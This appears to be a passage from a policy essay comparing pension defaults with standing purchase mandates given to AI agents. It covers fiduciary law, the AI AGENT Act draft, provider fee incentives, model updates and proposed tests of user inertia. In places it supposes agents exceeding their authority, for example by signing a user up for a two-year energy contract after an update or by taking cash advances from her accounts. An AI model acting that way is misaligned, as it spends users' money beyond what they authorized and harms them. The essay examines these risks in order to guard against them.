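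The Labor Department is revising how it applies these duties. In March 2026 it proposed to presume that employers had acted prudently if they properly considered six factors, including fees, liquidity and complexity. Private assets such as private equity would be eligible under the same test. The final version went to the White House for review on November 5, but its text was not yet public when *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026) appeared four days later. On November 23, the department also proposed changes that its officials expect will make environmental and social funds a rare choice (Almazora, 2026, *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*). These rules could change what counts as prudent, but they can't repeal the duty, which is in the statute.

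Firms that offer agents face much looser rules. Goodwin finds that the payment statutes don't settle disputes between users and providers over whether an agent exceeded its authority. Courts have to apply general legal principles case by case, looking at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Visa requires providers to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce her limits and keep records. These requirements help establish whether she authorized a purchase, but not whether it was a good one.

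The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a bill in Congress (Warner, 2026), would hold agents to rules much closer to those of pension law. The June draft would forbid an agent to benefit at its user's expense or to act against her reasonable expectations. The agent would have to act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person", which seems a slightly lower standard than ERISA's, which requires the care of a prudent person familiar with such matters. It would also have to keep real-time records, and users could not sign these protections away. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says the bill would give agents a "duty of loyalty to their user".

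Warner introduced the bill on July 21, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization. The June draft covers only agents that deal with online platforms that have more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so it apparently wouldn't cover an agent that bought only from a neighborhood pet shop.

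An employer that matches contributions saves money when an employee leaves the plan, whereas an agent provider may lose income when a customer leaves. Davidovic and Tourpe report that OpenAI introduced a 4 percent fee on sales made through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which it later scaled back. At that rate, an $80 monthly order of dog food would bring in $38.40 a year, and a $60 order would bring in $28.80. The provider would therefore earn more if the owner kept the mandate or if the agent favored expensive brands. The firms that run default funds also earn more when savers stay, but the employer has a duty to monitor the fund and its fees.

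### Agents that ask, and agents that cancel

A pension plan doesn't prompt an employee to review her contribution rate after she has twins, but an agent could prompt a similar review. If the dog's owner has postponed two deliveries in a row, the agent could ask whether she still wants the food, show what she has spent and offer to end the mandate.

The annual notice about the default fund is the closest equivalent in pensions, but it tells every saver much the same thing and asks for no decision. The Afghan experiment suggests that this difference matters, since text reminders had little effect and the offer of a consultation had much more. An agent could offer such help every few months at almost no cost. If it did, more people would probably revoke their standing instructions than the pension record suggests.

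But the provider decides whether and when to ask. A firm that earns money on each purchase might never ask, or might ask just after the agent has found a bargain. Asking too often could also fail, because users may start approving by reflex, as many Claude Code users seem to do. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the AI agent OpenClaw, points out that a spending alert comes too late, after the money has been spent. It recommends a ceiling that the agent can't exceed, so that the user doesn't have to watch for alerts.

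Users may also be able to end a mandate by telling the agent to stop, which takes far less effort than finding the right form from a pension provider. But a conversation gives the agent's provider a chance to talk the user out of leaving. It can also leave her wrongly believing that she has done enough, when the bank still treats the agent as authorized. Warner's draft would require an easy way to revoke an agent's access and a way to promptly notify the online platform. For payments, the bank must also receive the notice.

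### Updates under an unchanged mandate

The same mandate can produce different purchases after an agent's underlying model is updated. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers had a shopping agent choose from a catalog, then replaced its model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the updated version. The products and their attributes stayed the same, and the researchers randomized only their positions on the page. The updated agent chose some products more often and others less often, and the influence of a product's position also changed.

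Providers have since replaced both models, so the size of those shifts is weak evidence about current agents. The mechanism still applies whenever a provider changes the model that makes the choices. Under AP2, the key in a signed mandate identifies the agent but not its model version, so a provider could presumably switch models without asking the user to sign again.

An update can also widen what a loosely worded instruction allows. Suppose a user tells an agent to "take care of the electricity bill" when all it can do is pay the bill. A year later, the agent's provider adds the ability to switch electricity suppliers. The agent might now sign her up for a two-year contract under an instruction she gave with monthly payments in mind.

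Pension defaults such as target-date funds and auto-escalation change over time, like an agent's choices, but usually on a schedule. An employer that replaces the default fund has to describe the new one in its notices. Changes in how an agent chooses follow no equivalent schedule.

Updates will lead to more revocations only if users notice their effects. If the new model picks a slightly worse supplier, the user may never know. Her decision to keep the mandate would then reflect, at best, her opinion of the old agent. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organization, partly addresses this problem in its standard for AI financial products, which bars a product from widening its own authority, even by inferring from a user's behavior that she would approve. But a new model that makes different choices within its authority could still meet that requirement. A stricter rule would suspend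 a mandate after any update that substantially changes what the agent buys, until the user has seen some examples and agreed to continue.

### Dog food and household bills

The effect of these features depends on the mandate. The dog food mandate covers one kind of product, has an $80 limit and produces a heavy parcel every month. Suppose the same owner gives an agent a much broader mandate to manage her household bills. The agent can pay them, move money between her accounts to cover them, and change her energy, internet and insurance providers when it finds better deals.

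If the bills agent does its job, she sees little except that the lights stay on and no reminders arrive. She would probably notice a missed payment, but not an insurance premium that was $12 a month too high. To find that out, she would have to compare policies herself, which is the work she gave the agent a mandate to avoid.

Leaving is also harder with the bills. Canceling the dog food might take a minute, which we could value at $1. To take back her bills, she has to find out who gets paid and when, and make sure that nothing lapses in the meantime. Twelve bills at ten minutes each would take two hours, or $50 if she values her time at $25 an hour. If she is like the earlier naive procrastinator and feels her losses at once, she puts off leaving as long as the monthly loss is below 30 percent of the switching cost, which is 30 cents for the dog food and $15 for the bills. She could know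 that the bills agent was costing her $14 a month and still put off ending the mandate for years, losing $168 a year.

The numbers below are invented, but they show how the two mandates could produce misleading revocation rates.

| | Dog food | Household bills |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks about the mandate in a given month | 80% | 10% |
| Decides to end it, having thought about it | 3% | 10% |
| Follows through | 90% | 50% |
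| Revokes in a given month | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Still has the mandate after a year | 77% | 94% |

The bills agent looks far more popular, though people who think about it are more than three times as likely to want to end it. If it sent a clear monthly summary that got 60 percent of users to think about the mandate, the monthly revocation rate would rise to 3 percent, only 69 percent of users would still have the mandate after a year, and the ranking would reverse. The provider could therefore raise or lower its revocation rate by changing how it reports to customers, even if the agent managed their bills no better or worse.

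The timing of cancellations should differ as well. Owners will probably end dog food mandates at a fairly steady rate as dogs change diet, die or move to another home, often without any complaint about the agent. People are more likely to revoke mandates to pay bills in bursts, after an overdraft, a missed payment or a news story about an agent that went wrong.

The pension comparison works better for household bills than for dog food. Both a pension and a mandate to pay bills run without the person watching, so the person can lose money for a long time without noticing. But the mandate lacks the legal protection that makes a pension less dangerous to ignore. Davidovic and Tourpe mention AI personal finance apps that drew criticism for suggesting cash advances when users' balances ran low, even where borrowing would leave them worse off. An agent with broad authority over someone's accounts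 might be able to take the advance itself.

### Tests that could replace the analogy

Providers don't need pension evidence to find out how people treat mandates. Four tests would show whether users keep mandates out of inertia or pay attention and keep only the ones they want.

| Test | Expected result if inertia keeps mandates in place | Expected result if users keep only what they want |
|---|---|---|
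| Random preset spending limits | After a year, many users still have the limit they were given | The groups' limits converge within a few months |
| Mandates that expire unless renewed | Far fewer stay active than when mandates continue until revoked | About as many stay active |
| Active choice at the start | Users choose limits far from the preset, and the preset group is slow to catch up | The preset group soon has similar limits |
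| Review by passive users | Many change or end the mandate | Few do |

**Preset limits.** A provider could randomly give new users a monthly limit of $50, $100 or $200, and let everyone change it. It should also record how often the limit blocks a purchase, because someone who spends $30 a month has no reason to adjust any of the three limits. Leaving hers unchanged would not be evidence of inertia. The provider could also test whether the limit affects revocations, but to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in yearly revocations from 10 to 13 percent, it would need about 1,800 users in each of the two groups it compared.

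The same experiment could show whether low limits protect people. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* recommends giving agents narrow permissions by default and letting users widen them, but acknowledges that its evidence doesn't show that doing so would have prevented any incident. Comparing losses and disputes across the three groups would provide much better evidence.

Consumer Reports' standard would make all open-ended authorizations expire after a set period unless the user renewed them. A provider could test this by making half of its authorizations expire after three months and letting the rest continue until users revoke them. As in the newspaper experiment, the provider would have to assign people to a group before they see the offer and count everyone who saw it, including those who refuse.

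Suppose 85 percent of the open-ended mandates and 50 percent of the expiring ones are still active after six months. If equal numbers of people accepted each offer and the two groups were otherwise alike, the default would have decided the outcome for at least 35 percent of users. We still wouldn't know which group was closer to getting what it wanted. Some users in the first group may be paying for things they no longer need, while some in the second may have run out of dog food because they missed a message. The provider could learn more by checking how many people granted a new mandate soon after the old one lapsed.

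In an active-choice test, a random group of new users would have to enter a spending limit and an end date, with no suggested values, while the others started with presets. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for an agent and mostly told it to ask them. They then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. An "ask me each time" option would therefore let people postpone the decision, and the provider should count those answers separately.

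The most direct way to learn what passive users want is to ask a random sample of them to review their mandates. Suppose 10,000 people have had a mandate for a year, 500 have revoked it, and the other 9,500 have never changed anything. The provider picks 400 of the 9,500 at random, shows them what the agent has bought and what it cost, and asks them to keep, change or end the mandate before they next use the app. If 60 of them end it, the estimate for all passive users is 15 percent, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Including the 500 who had already revoked, about 19 percent of all users would have ended the mandate if asked, almost four times the 5 percent who did so without being asked.

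This works only if nearly everyone in the sample answers. When Carroll and colleagues mailed a survey to employees who had not joined their company's plan, only 8 percent replied. A provider with a similar response rate would mostly hear from its more attentive customers. The two choices also need to be equally prominent. If the screen had a large "keep" button and a small gray link to cancel, the answers would reflect its design rather than customers' preferences.

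Banks would struggle to run these tests on their own. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Providers have both kinds of record but also a reason not to publish bad results. An outside researcher or regulator could reduce that problem by registering the design and main measures before the test began.

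Each test should cover both narrow mandates, such as buying dog food, and broad ones, such as handling household bills. If inertia depends on how visible the results are and how hard it is to leave, defaults should matter much more for the bills than for the dog food. Dog owners would see a parcel every month and could cancel from their phones, so if they turned out to be just as passive, pensions would be a better guide to agent mandates than the differences between the two suggest.
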